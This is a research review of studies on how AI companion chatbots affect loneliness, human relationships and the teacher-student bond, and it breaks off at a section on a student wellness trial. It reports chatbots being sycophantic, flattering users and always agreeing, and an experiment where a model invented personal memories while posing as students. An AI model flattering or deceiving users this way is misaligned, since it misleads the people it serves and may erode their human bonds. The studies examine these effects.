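# How AI Companionship Affects Human Relationships and Teaching

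## What AI companionship is and how it might change human bonds

AI companionship is the use of a chatbot, a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language, for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some companies sell chatbots for this purpose. Users of Replika, which dates from 2017, give their chatbot a name and an appearance and choose whether it acts as a friend or a romantic partner. On Character.AI, people talk to fictional heroes, invented partners, mentors and therapists. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, says these products differ from ordinary AI assistants because they respond with empathy rather than neutrally, have no set task, and are designed for a long-term bond. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) reports that the number of active companion apps grew from 16 in 2022 to 337 in July 2025, and De Freitas cites a survey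 in which nearly three quarters of American teenagers had tried an AI companion.

Most people who look for company in AI seem to find it somewhere else, in a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which they use mainly for practical tasks. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, asked 2,028 British adults, a sample that matched the census, about the past year. A third of them had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, and 4% did so every day. Within that third, 68% had used a general-purpose assistant and 5% a dedicated companion. (Respondents could tick several products, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which presents the same survey.)

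People also use the two kinds of product in overlapping ways. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 202 heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika and interviewed 30. Some confided in ChatGPT, and some had Replika help with their writing. People often start confiding in a chatbot without intending to. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a worker who asks for help with a tense email, complains about the colleague in passing, and gets sympathy along with the draft. The paper puts emotional support at about 3% of interactions on ChatGPT and Claude, which is a small share but still a very large number of interactions.

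So AI companions are better defined by use than by product. A chatbot is a companion when someone turns to it for friendship, romance or emotional support, whatever its maker intended. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) instead defines companions by capability. It covers any system "capable of meeting a user's social needs" that can sustain a relationship over several conversations, and exempts bots used only for purposes like customer service or technical help. A general-purpose assistant could well count under that wording, but Shi and colleagues want the law to cover such assistants explicitly.

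People have long formed attachments through machines, but usually to a person at the other end. *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) contrasts earlier digital media, which connected users to content or to other people, with AI companions, which simulate the other party. A companion is always available and needs nothing in return. These differences make its effect on a person's ties with friends, partners, family and teachers hard to predict from experience with the telephone or social media.

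### What researchers measure

Researchers measure several parts of human bonds separately. They count how many people someone saw in a week and how long they spent together. They ask about support, such as whether the person has anyone to call in a crisis. They also ask how close the person feels to particular friends or relatives and how satisfied they are with their social life.

WHO's *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025) describes loneliness as the painful feeling that comes from a gap between the connections people have and those they want, and distinguishes it from social isolation, an objective lack of contact. People can be lonely in a crowded dormitory or content with one visitor a week. *Researchers examine the relationship between loneliness and being alone* (Rajalakshmi, 2023) reports that psychologists at the University of Arizona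 estimated how much time more than 400 people spent alone from short sound recordings that a phone app made every 12 minutes. Time alone and loneliness overlapped by only 3%, so time alone barely predicted how lonely people felt. Among people over 67, the overlap was about 25%.

Well-being is broader still. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured it with statements such as "I am satisfied with my life" and "I feel good most of the time", and only one item was "I feel lonely". Averaging the items can easily hide a real change in loneliness. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for two weeks. Loneliness fell and in-person contact rose, but general well-being did not measurably change.

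AI companionship is a further reason to measure loneliness separately from relationships, because a chatbot can affect the feeling directly. Someone who feels heard by an AI companion may score lower on loneliness the next day and still have the same number of friends, or fewer. Feeling less lonely is good for that person, but it is weak evidence about their bonds with other people.

### The relational side of teaching

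In schools, students learn partly because of their bonds with teachers. Suppose a thirteen-year-old adds fractions by adding the tops and then the bottoms, so that a half plus a third makes two fifths. His teacher points out that two fifths is less than the half he started with, shows him how to find a common denominator, and marks his next five attempts. So far she has given him explanation and feedback. She has also noticed that he stopped putting his hand up a few weeks ago, and she asks him about it after class. She tells him he can manage the harder worksheet and that she wants it on Thursday. When she asks for it on Thursday, he has done it, partly because he knew she would ask and did not want to let her down.

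The relational side of teaching includes the teacher's attention, the student's trust in her, her expectations of him and his accountability to her. Psychologists would connect it with relatedness, which *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) defines as feeling connected, cared for and socially significant. In self-determination theory, an influential account of motivation, relatedness is one of three basic needs, along with competence and autonomy.

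Tutoring software can already explain the fractions and mark the five attempts. A chatbot could also say everything the teacher said to the boy and bring up the worksheet on Thursday, but we would have to test whether he would do the worksheet for it. If he is motivated by the reminder and the high expectation, software should be able to provide both. If he works because his teacher cares whether he does, software will fail, or will succeed only with students who believe that it cares too. Students who take their questions to an AI tutor also have fewer reasons to approach their teacher.

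### Three predictions

That side effect is an example of displacement, the prediction that AI takes time, attention or requests for help that would otherwise have gone to people. Most obviously, someone who spends an evening with a chatbot doesn't spend it with friends. Zhao and colleagues point out that asking a mother for a recipe or a colleague for ideas also starts a conversation, and that people lose this occasion to talk when an assistant answers first. Zhang and colleagues add that friends and relatives lose company too, though they never chose to be replaced. They also suspect that AI's constant availability makes human give-and-take feel like hard work by comparison.

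The opposite prediction is that AI helps people connect. A shy person might use it to rehearse a difficult conversation. An AI companion might also serve as what attachment theory, the psychology of close emotional bonds, calls a secure base, meaning a relationship that gives someone the confidence to explore, as a reliable parent does for a small child. De Freitas thinks companions could do this, but he rates the evidence for it as more tentative than the evidence for any of his other claims about them. AI assistants might also help people finish work sooner and spend the time saved with friends.

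The third possibility is selection, meaning that lonely people choose AI more often. Heavy users would then be lonelier than others even if chatbots had no effect on loneliness.

A single survey cannot distinguish displacement from selection, because both predict that heavy users will be lonely. Randomised trials and panel studies can do better. In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to conditions by chance, so the groups start out alike and a later difference can be attributed to the condition. In a panel study, researchers survey the same people repeatedly without assigning them to conditions. Displacement and selection predict different results in these two designs.

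| Prediction | Trial that gives people AI | Trial that takes AI away | Panel study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI displaces people | Less contact with people, eventually more loneliness | More contact, less loneliness | Heavier AI use is followed by less human contact |
| AI helps people connect | More contact, or better contact | Less contact, or worse | Heavier AI use is followed by more human contact |
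| Lonelier people choose AI | No difference between groups | No difference between groups | Loneliness is followed by heavier AI use, but AI use does not predict later loneliness |

More than one row may be true at once. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults for a year and found signs of a loop: disconnected people turned to chatbots, and chatbot use was then associated with more loneliness. They call the analysis exploratory. The same product may also affect people differently. A chatbot that comforts people without affecting their friendships would lower loneliness in a trial but leave their contact with others unchanged, which fits none of the three rows.

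### How to read the numbers

Because studies use different questionnaires, researchers convert their results into standard deviations (SDs), which measure how spread out a group's scores are. If people average 45 on a loneliness questionnaire and about two thirds of them score between 35 and 55, the SD is 10 points, and an effect of 0.10 SD is one point.

Zhao and colleagues assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day, and loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. A fall of that size would move a person of average loneliness from the 50th percentile to about the 46th, if scores follow a bell curve. If the groups began level, a random person from the two-week group would be less lonely than a random person from the one-day group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the longer break made no difference.

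That is a small effect, and most people would not notice it in a friend. It can still matter when hundreds of millions of people use a product. An average change of 0.10 SD could also mean that everyone shifted by one point, or that one person in ten shifted by ten points and the rest did not change. Researchers call an effect statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time, so a significant effect can still be small.

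Panel studies, which survey the same people more than once, need more careful interpretation. They can test whether, among people who were equally lonely in March, those who used chatbots more were lonelier by June. Statisticians do this by adjusting for the March score, which removes differences that already existed but not the effects of events in between. Someone whose relationship ends in April may both download a companion app and feel lonelier by June, so the app could appear to have caused the loneliness. Participants also drop out, and those who stay may differ from those who leave. Of the 1,182 Character.AI users whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed, 439 came back a year later, a loss of 63%.

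Mediation analysis tests whether an effect runs through an intermediate step. Zhang and colleagues suspected that heavy companion use lowers well-being by reducing time with people. Users whose chatbot use was one standard deviation (SD) more intense spent 0.17 SD less time with others in person, and each extra SD of in-person time was associated with about 0.14 SD higher well-being. Multiplying these two figures gives an indirect effect of roughly 0.02 SD lower well-being for each SD increase in intensity of use.

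The calculation is simple, but the causal claim is much harder to defend. Zhang and colleagues asked about time in person only in the later survey, which also supplied the figures for chatbot use and well-being in this calculation. The results would look the same if people had turned to chatbots because they had few friends to see. A randomised trial solves only part of this problem, because researchers assign AI use at random but participants still decide how much they socialise. Zhao and colleagues also ran a mediation analysis on their trial, and rightly labelled it exploratory.

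### The Internet paradox

The first findings about a new technology may not hold up, as early research on the Internet shows. In 1995 and 1996, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave families in Pittsburgh a computer and an Internet connection for a study called HomeNet. *Internet paradox* (Kraut, Patterson and colleagues, 1998) reported on 169 people in 73 of these households during their first one to two years online. Those who used the Internet more talked less with their families at home, had shrinking social circles, and became lonelier and more depressed. The paradox was that they used it largely to communicate. The *New York Times* reported the finding on its front page on August 30, 1998, under a headline about a "Sad, Lonely World".

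In *Internet Paradox Revisited*, Kraut, Kiesler and colleagues (2001) followed 208 people from the project for up to three years and found that the harm had faded. Only a link with stress remained (Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues, 2001, *Internet Evolution and Social Impact*), and in the later period heavier use went with falling depressive symptoms. In a second sample, of people who had just bought a computer or a television, most did better with more Internet use, although introverts and people with little support did worse. The researchers had hoped to run a controlled trial on this sample by offering free Internet access to half of the computer buyers, but within six months 84% of the other half had got online anyway. It is similarly hard to find a comparison group without AI in 2026, which is one reason Zhao and colleagues took AI away from existing users instead of giving it to new ones.

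Kiesler and colleagues could not tell why the harm had faded. Their participants had more experience by then, but many more of their friends and relatives had also come online, giving them more people they knew to write to. If the second explanation is right, the precedent is less reassuring about AI companions than it looks, because users of a companion app still talk to an AI rather than a friend, however many others join.

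## Two weeks of texting: a chatbot, a fellow student or a journal

To find out how much that difference matters, Ruo-Ning Li, Dunigan Folk, Abhay Singh, Lyle Ungar and Elizabeth Dunn had some students text a chatbot and others text a fellow student. They recruited 296 students in their first semester of university, when many have left their friends and family and have not yet made new friends. The *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* published the results in 2026.

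UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, the University of British Columbia's own account of the study, describes how researchers randomly assigned students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. One group texted a first-year student they did not know, another chatted with a bot called Sam, and the third wrote one sentence a day in a journal. All three groups used Discord, a messaging app. The students filled in the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a standard questionnaire about feelings such as being left out or lacking companionship, before the study and on day 15.

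Sam ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. According to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, the researchers instructed it to pay close attention, respond with empathy and act as a "friendly, positive, and supportive AI friend" for someone new to college. In Hepburn's *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?*, Li explained that the team drew on research into what makes a friend supportive, so Sam acknowledged feelings, encouraged students when they had good news and asked follow-up questions. Sam also had a memory, so a student could pick up a conversation from three days earlier. Li's team expected Sam to do about as well as a random classmate.

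Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted another student, but by about 2% among those who chatted with the chatbot Sam, the same as in the journal group. A student who began with 40 points on the questionnaire would end near 36 after a 9% fall and near 39 after a 2% fall. Students sent eight to ten messages a day whether they were texting Sam or a person, so the gap does not come from the Sam group talking less.

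Students reported less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after journaling, but only those with a human partner had a more positive mood and felt less isolated. Li's team left the chat rooms open for another week after the two weeks ended. A third of the human pairs kept texting, compared with 14% of the students with Sam and 3% of the journal writers.

Students with Sam did not become lonelier than the journal group, so the trial gives no sign of harm within two weeks.

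### Relief after a single session

Earlier experiments had made AI companions look much better. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) paid online workers to spend 15 minutes on one of five activities. The workers answered three questions from the UCLA loneliness scale just before and after, and the researchers converted the answers to a 100-point scale. The chatbot ran on a version of GPT-3.

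| Activity for 15 minutes | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatting with an AI they believed was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Chatting with another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Using YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Loneliness fell by about 7 points after a chat with either the AI or a person. The fall after watching YouTube was not statistically significant, and people who did nothing became lonelier.

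However, the comparison between AI and person includes only 54 people in the first group and 46 in the second. The published statistics imply a margin of error of nearly 7 points on the difference between the groups, which is as large as the relief. The human partner could have been much better or worse than the chatbot without the experiment detecting it.

People who answer the same loneliness questions twice in twenty minutes can guess what the researchers hope to see. So De Freitas and colleagues ran another experiment, with 713 people, in which they asked about loneliness only at the end. People who had chatted with the companion scored 25.6 for loneliness, compared with 36.9 for people who had used a bot that could only help with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion, so the companion probably does relieve loneliness.

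How long it lasts is a separate matter, and the same team's week-long experiment is the most useful evidence on it. Participants chatted for 15 minutes a day with a companion built on GPT-4, this time with a memory, and rated their loneliness before and after each chat. A control group only answered the loneliness questions once a day. On average the chat took loneliness from 36.6 to 30.7, and it helped every day. But loneliness in the control group also fell, by about 1.4 points a day, although these people had talked to nobody. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the daily check-ins may have felt caring in themselves. (Something similar might explain the 2% fall among Li's journal writers.)

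Before each day's chat, the chatbot group scored 36.6 on average, no better than the control group, which scored 37.1 on day two and 33.1 on day five. The gap between the control group and people who had just finished a chat did not widen during the week either. The relief seems to wear off by the next day and not build up.

If so, Li's result and the single-session result are compatible. De Freitas and colleagues measured loneliness within minutes of a chat, while Li's team compared students' answers on day 15 with those from before the study. A companion could easily improve the first measure every day without changing the second, which is consistent with Li's description of the chatbot as a "digital painkiller".

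The comparison groups also differ. Sitting alone for 15 minutes without a phone made people almost 5 points lonelier, which makes any activity look good by comparison. Li's journal writers had a small task and otherwise went about their lives. The human partner in the single session was an anonymous stranger doing the same paid job, whereas Li's students texted a classmate for two weeks.

### Feeling heard, and by whom

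De Freitas and colleagues attribute most of the drop in loneliness to feeling heard. They assigned 1,381 people to one of three chatbots, all built on GPT-4 but given different instructions. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points after a chat with a warm companion and by 2.1 after a chat with a formal assistant. It did not change measurably after a chat with a bot that could only do grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Ratings of how heard people felt were 71, 25 and 12 out of 100, in the same order.

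Feeling heard also depends on who people think is listening. Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak sent people messages written by either an AI or a person and told them, truly or falsely, which it was. USC (2024), the researchers' university, reports that people felt more heard by the messages the AI had written, but less heard when they believed a message came from an AI. The two effects roughly cancelled out. The researchers' paper, *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), calls the negative effect of the AI label a key challenge for using AI as emotional support. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same data, because people who received correctly labelled messages felt equally heard by AI and by humans.

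Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* describes nine studies by Matan Rubin and colleagues, in which more than 6,000 people wrote about an emotional experience and received a reply. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told half the participants that theirs came from another person, and these participants rated the replies as more empathic. Believing that a person wrote the reply made little difference when it only showed an understanding of what the participant felt, and more when it expressed shared feeling or concern. This fits the idea that people believe an AI can understand them but doubt that it cares.

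In the first of these studies, the label effect was 0.34 SD. Dora Zhao, a doctoral student at Stanford, repeated the study with 272 people and a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found an effect of 0.47 SD (Zhao, 2025, *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*). So better models do not seem to have removed the penalty, at least by late 2025.

All of these experiments concern a single reply. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a conversation. It used the Fast Friends Procedure, in which two strangers take turns answering questions meant to create closeness quickly. The 492 participants, all students at German universities, answered eight questions online and read a partner's answer after each one. The researchers had collected the partners'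 answers beforehand, but participants thought the exchange was live. Some answers came from six real students and the others from PaLM 2, a Google model, answering as six students it had invented. Afterwards participants showed how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, with more overlap meaning more closeness.

When participants believed their partner was human, the AI's answers to personal questions produced more closeness than the real students' answers (4.48 against 3.85, a difference of about 0.36 SD). On small-talk questions, the students' answers produced more closeness than the AI's (4.33 against 3.82), but that difference was not statistically significant. Kleinert and colleagues counted the words in each answer that referred to the self, emotions or other people, and found more of them in the AI's answers. People felt closer to partners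 whose answers contained more of these words.

This advantage is odd because PaLM 2 had no memories and made them up. A chatbot that is honest about being a chatbot could not describe a childhood as its own.

Participants felt less close to their partner when the researchers said it was an AI (3.72) than when they said it was human (4.17). Both averages include the AI's answers and real students' answers. Participants also wrote less to a partner they believed was an AI, about 182 words compared with 198. People who knowingly exchanged answers with an AI still felt about one point closer to it at the end than at the start.

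The paper's full title says that AI beats humans "only when labelled as human", which goes further than the data. That claim would require the AI's advantage to shrink reliably when the label changes from human to AI, but Kleinert and colleagues found no statistically significant interaction between the label and the real source. The experiment does show that the AI's answers created more closeness than a human's when both were labelled as human, and that people felt somewhat less close to a partner labelled as an AI, whoever wrote the answers.

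*10 questions to fall in love with a chatbot* (Szczuka, Mühl and colleagues, 2026) showed 307 people ten AI-written answers from the dating profile of a possible match. The quality of the answers and how human they seemed significantly affected closeness and romantic interest, but whether the profile was labelled as human or AI did not.

### What the classmate had that Sam lacked

A lack of empathy does not explain Sam's poor result. Li's team had a GPT model rate about 2,000 of the daily conversations, and it scored Sam's messages well above the students' for empathy and engagement. A language model may favour text like its own, but Yin's human participants also preferred the AI's messages when AI and human messages had the same label.

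Li's explanation is reciprocity. With a chatbot, she says, "you never have the chance to give something back". Students did express less empathy to Sam than to their human partners. However, the researchers did not assign anyone to give more or less, so students could instead have offered Sam less support because they already felt less close to it. Kleinert's data support the reciprocity explanation only weakly. Participants felt closer when their partner disclosed more, but their own disclosure had no significant association with closeness. Telling someone about yourself is different from supporting them, though, and the exchange in Kleinert's study lasted 15 minutes. A better test would use a chatbot that asks students for advice, or human partners who only listen.

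People may also value the effort behind a human reply. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants chose repeatedly between a deck of replies from humans and a deck from an AI, both truthfully labeled. They chose humans more often, but when they did choose the AI, they rated its replies as better and as showing more effort. So the effort visible in the text doesn't explain why they preferred humans. Effort may still matter because a person who writes back gives up some of their own time, which a chatbot doesn't do however long its message is.

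The prospect of meeting seems more promising to me as an explanation than either of these.

Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, reports that the human pairs met briefly in person in the laboratory before they began texting. De Freitas criticizes the trial for this and also questions whether Sam had a memory, a question Li's interview settles. A classmate can also suggest a study group or introduce someone to other people, and about a third of the students with human partners swapped contact details. Perhaps the texts mattered mostly as the start of an acquaintance.

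This would account for both sets of results. Talking to a person had no detectable advantage over talking to the AI in the single session, where the human partner was anonymous and nobody expected to meet, but it did have one in Li's trial, where a friendship could follow. If this explanation is right, students who texted an anonymous person at a distant university might do no better than those who texted Sam. Petrova suggests pairing strangers entirely online, which would be a first step towards testing this.

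Believing that someone is there probably matters too. In Rubin's studies, many people chose to wait for a human reply rather than get an AI's immediately, and some chose to wait just to have a person read what they had written, without replying. But the label effect seems too small to explain Li's result alone. In Yin's experiment, it brought a correctly labelled AI down to the level of a human, whereas Sam ended up level with a one-sentence journal. The label's effect would have to grow over the two weeks to explain that difference. Researchers could test this by presenting Sam as a student for two weeks, but deceiving lonely people for that long would be hard to justify.

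### How far the result reaches

GPT-4o mini was a small model and is old by late 2026. Newer models can hold longer, more natural conversations. More empathy would probably not help, since Sam's messages already contained more of it than the students' did, but a better memory or a natural voice might. Instructions also matter. De Freitas and colleagues got very different results from one model by changing its prompt, so Li's trial is stronger evidence about Sam than about companions in general.

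The choice of students as participants is a more serious limitation. Most were not very lonely to begin with, which left little room for improvement, and they lived among thousands of possible friends. Dunn, the senior researcher on the trial, thinks AI companions could be more valuable to isolated people, such as some of the elderly. The researchers also assigned Sam to students who had not asked for a chatbot. Li notes that people who readily see human qualities in objects or animals may feel more connected to a chatbot, and such people are presumably more common among those who download a companion app.

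With only about a hundred students per group, the trial could easily have missed a benefit of 0.1 or 0.2 SD. Two weeks was also too short to detect slow effects, good or bad, on students' other relationships. Other researchers have assigned people to chatbots for three and four weeks, with much larger samples.

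## Three and four weeks of assigned chatbot use

The best known of the longer trials came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended), for nine groups of roughly 109 people. They measured loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, which roughly means use that someone struggles to control.

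The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes, although the conversations differed between groups. With about 327 people in each mode, the researchers would probably have detected a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two modes, such as text and the engaging voice. So the choice of mode probably matters little over a month, at least for people who chat as briefly as these participants, who averaged about five minutes a day. Even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes.

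However, in every group, people who chose to use the chatbot more were consistently lonelier, saw less of other people, and showed more dependence on the chatbot and more problematic use.

This pattern is not evidence that chatting causes loneliness, because Fang's team randomly assigned the mode and topic but let participants choose how long to chat beyond five minutes. Lonelier people may have chatted for longer. The researchers adjusted for participants' loneliness at the start, but a questionnaire measures loneliness imperfectly, so one of two people with the same starting score may be lonelier. If that person also chats for longer, minutes of use will appear to predict loneliness at the end of the month even if they have no effect on it. To test the effect of heavy use, researchers would have to assign it, for example by asking some people to chat for five minutes a day and others for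 forty.

Early press coverage often combined the two results. Engadget's *Joint studies from OpenAI and MIT found links between loneliness and ChatGPT use* said "Higher chatbot usage translates to higher loneliness". AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* (2025) described the trial as part of a larger study that also analysed millions of ChatGPT conversations, and presented heavy users' poor results as a main finding of the whole study. Readers who see a randomised trial and loneliness among heavy users reported together are likely to assume that the trial tested heavy use.

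The same AI Frontiers article quotes Fang asking whether loneliness drives use or use drives loneliness, and Gulf News' *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness* also says the direction is unclear, so this caveat was available from the start.

The paper has also changed. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, summarise an earlier version. In that version, loneliness and socialising both fell very slightly across all the groups over the four weeks. They point out that, without a comparison group, this may only reflect a change in the wider population. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) still says that mode and type of conversation influenced dependence, which the current version does not support.

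### Replika against word games

Since everyone in Fang's trial used ChatGPT, the trial can't show whether a month with a chatbot is better or worse than a month without one. Guingrich and Graziano, at Princeton University, included a group without a chatbot. They recruited 183 Americans online and assigned each to one of two tasks for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. One group chatted with Replika about whatever they liked. The other played *New York Times* word games such as Wordle and Connections, which also involve typing alone on a device and have similar streaks and adverts. Guingrich checked time-stamped screenshots from the participants, who did their task 6.6 days a week on average.

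Among the 155 people who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. The 18-item social health questionnaire includes items on satisfaction with friendships, relatives and a partner, and on whether the person could count on support in a crisis. With 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 0.3 standard deviations, so the study could easily have missed a real effect of 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations in either direction.

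The only significant difference was in the desire for company. On days 7 and 14, the Replika users agreed more strongly that they wanted someone to talk to, support or company (about 1.9 against 1.5 on a five-point scale), but the difference had disappeared by day 21. Perhaps using the chatbot made them want more conversation, or perhaps it left them wanting human company.

Guingrich and Graziano then asked why some people felt that Replika had affected their relationships and others did not. They propose that people who want company are more inclined to anthropomorphise the chatbot, attributing feelings, consciousness and intentions to it, and that because they treat it as a person, the chats affect how they deal with real people.

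The researchers tested this with a mediation analysis. They measured desire to connect on day 1, before participants knew which task they would get. For the last link, participants rated how harmful or helpful the daily task had been for their social interactions and their relationships with family and friends, from 1 (very harmful) to 7 (very helpful). The researchers scored impact as the distance from the neutral 4, so ratings of 2 and 6 both count as an impact of 2. The word-game players answered the same questions about their games.

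| Link | Replika | Word games |
|---|---|---|
| Desire to connect → anthropomorphism | 0.54 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Anthropomorphism → reported impact | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| The two links multiplied | 0.16 | 0.02 (not significant) |

In the Replika group, anthropomorphism accounts for a little over half of the association between wanting company and reporting an impact. The reported impact was mostly good. The more people anthropomorphised Replika, the more helpful they said it had been for their relationships, with a correlation of 0.71 by day 21.

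The word-game column is a reason to be careful about the second link. People who attributed humanlike qualities to a crossword also reported that it had affected their social lives more, and the association was as strong as it was for Replika. A crossword is unlikely to change someone's friendships by seeming conscious. More likely, some people give higher ratings on every question, or people who enjoyed their task rated everything about it generously. The same habits could produce the link in the Replika group. The first link is distinctive to Replika, since people who wanted company tended to see humanlike qualities in the chatbot but not in the crossword.

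It is also hard for participants to report Replika's impact accurately, because they would need to know how the past week with their family would have gone without it. Their answers are good evidence of what they believe, which matters because people who think a chatbot helps their marriage will probably keep using it. But if Replika had improved the relationships of those who anthropomorphised it most, we would expect them to score higher on social health too, and Guingrich and Graziano found no significant association between anthropomorphism and social health.

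### A friendlier or a colder chatbot

Replika is built to be friendly, and a British trial tested whether this friendliness matters. Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,028 adults about their use of AI for companionship, then had them talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The chatbot ran on Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download, and the researchers varied how strongly it encouraged users to form a relationship with it.

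Kirk's team used a steering vector to control how relationship-seeking the chatbot was, meaning how much it joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and showed an interest in the user's life. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and the team found a direction in these numbers that corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour. Adding a vector in that direction makes the model friendlier, subtracting it makes the model colder, and the amount added or subtracted sets the strength. A written instruction would have been easier, but participants could have undone it by asking the chatbot to behave differently. In the team's tests, such requests barely affected the steered model.

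Researchers randomly assigned each participant a chatbot with one of five levels of friendliness, from very cold to very friendly. They also randomized whether participants discussed emotional and personal topics or British policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91% completed the month.

Kirk's team measured human bonds with a combined score called social health, based on questionnaires about loneliness and about contact with and support from family and friends. At the end of the month, people with a friendly chatbot and people with a cold one differed by 0.04 SD, with a margin of error of about 0.06 SD either way. This estimate is precise enough to make it unlikely that a month of friendliness, compared with coldness, does much to a person's social life. Memory made no difference either.

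Friendliness did change how people felt about the chatbot. After the first session they rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points. Yet people with a friendly chatbot were about 6 points sadder when each week's conversations ended, and said they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as "wanting" the chatbot more without "liking" it more, a pattern that psychologists know from addiction. However, sadness rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose a daily routine that most had enjoyed, so some of it may be ordinary regret.

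Very friendly versions did worse than moderately friendly ones on most of these measures. Kirk's team also scored 100 commercial and open models and found that the typical 2025 release was already fairly close to the level of friendliness that produced the most attachment.

After a month, people who had discussed emotional topics with the chatbot had slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed policy (by 0.06 SD). Kirk and colleagues also compared both groups with a separate sample of about 1,500 people who had talked to the chatbot only once. The emotional group did about as well as that sample and the policy group did slightly better, which suggests that the emotional conversations mainly failed to help, rather than doing harm. But people were not randomly assigned to the one-time sample or the month-long groups, so the two may have differed in other ways.

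### A chatbot that always agrees

Steering the model towards friendliness also made it more sycophantic: it agreed with users and flattered them more. This could plausibly affect people's relationships, because friends and partners do not always agree. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial of this effect with 1,364 American adults. Participants in three groups each had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which affirmed the views of one group, stayed neutral with another and challenged the third. A fourth group got no chatbot.

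People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than people who talked to the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, or 0.20 SD), but they did not spend measurably less time with others. The difference in satisfaction seems to come from people comparing how well the AI and the humans in their lives understood them. On average, people with the neutral chatbot felt better understood by the humans than by the AI, by 0.56 points. With the sycophantic chatbot this gap shrank to 0.13 points, and satisfaction was lower where the gap had shrunk more.

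An earlier experiment by the same team, with 592 people, suggests how this might begin. After a single conversation about a personal problem, those who talked to the sycophantic version expected it to take more effort for a friend, relative or partner to understand them (0.18 SD). They also felt more strongly that they had talked the problem through enough (0.26 SD). Zhang and colleagues had suspected, from their survey of Character.AI users, that AI makes human give-and-take feel like hard work. Ibrahim's experiment supports that suspicion, but it measured expectations, not what happened when people next saw their friends.

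Ibrahim and colleagues tested another 1,099 people to see whether the sycophantic chatbot, by always taking their side, increased their blame for the person they had quarrelled with. They found no increase after one conversation.

The satisfaction result is the best evidence from these trials that a chatbot can harm human bonds, but it has weaknesses. Ibrahim's team preregistered the measure only as exploratory. They also chose dilemmas in which the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that flattery would matter as much as possible. Most importantly, the result compares only the two chatbots, because the satisfaction question was in the weekly surveys and the group without a chatbot answered only the first and last surveys. Sycophantic AI may therefore have lowered satisfaction, or neutral AI may have raised it.

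The result still matters even though the neutral version is artificial, because ordinary chatbots lean towards flattery. The researchers needed a second model to strip the affirming language from the neutral chatbot's replies. When 500 people tried all three versions without labels, 55% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, usually because they felt it understood them best or was easiest to talk to.

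### Evidence for a secure base

A well-designed companion might still help people connect with each other. The best support for this idea comes from a six-week trial with students at several universities, which De Freitas, Cachia and others published in *NEJM AI* in 2026. The researchers gave some students a wellness companion app and gave the others nothing. Students with the app became less lonely, their well-being improved, and they felt more connected to their university.

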